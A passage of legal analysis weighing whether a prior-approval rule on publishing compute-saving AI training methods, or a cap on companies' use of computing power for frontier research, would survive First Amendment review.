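> No person may publish a method that halves the computing power needed to train a frontier model unless the Secretary of Commerce has first approved publication as consistent with national security.

This clause restricts speech because of its content, and it applies equally to students and large companies. The phrase "consistent with national security" gives the Secretary almost the same discretion that the encryption rules gave officials. Even if Congress added a deadline, a precise standard and an appeal, the government would probably still have to prove that a particular paper would cause direct and immediate damage. A secrecy requirement is easier to defend when it binds people who accepted it in return for access to government secrets. In 1980 the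 Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer.

Alternatively, Congress could restrict the use of computing power:

> In any calendar quarter, a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the preceding twelve months may use no more than 40 per cent of its computing power, counted in standard chip-hours, for that research. This section does not restrict the publication of research.

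Researchers could still publish whatever they discovered, and no official would read a paper before it appeared. The Ninth Circuit panel contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. An official could censor a newspaper by denying it a permit for a printing plant, but building permit laws give officials few chances to censor. The computing clause gives them even fewer, because Congress has already set the percentage.

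A developer's best reply is probably that a model needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of large newspapers, and the cap would also fall on a handful of companies. The government could answer that Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas the cap applies to heavy users of computing power because of a danger unrelated to any message.

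If the court still found some effect on speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. It would need evidence that frontier research is dangerous and that the cap would help, but not proof that any particular experiment would cause a disaster. The definition of research should therefore depend on whether the work makes models more capable. If Congress exempted research on models that express approved political views, for example, the clause would again restrict speech because of its content.
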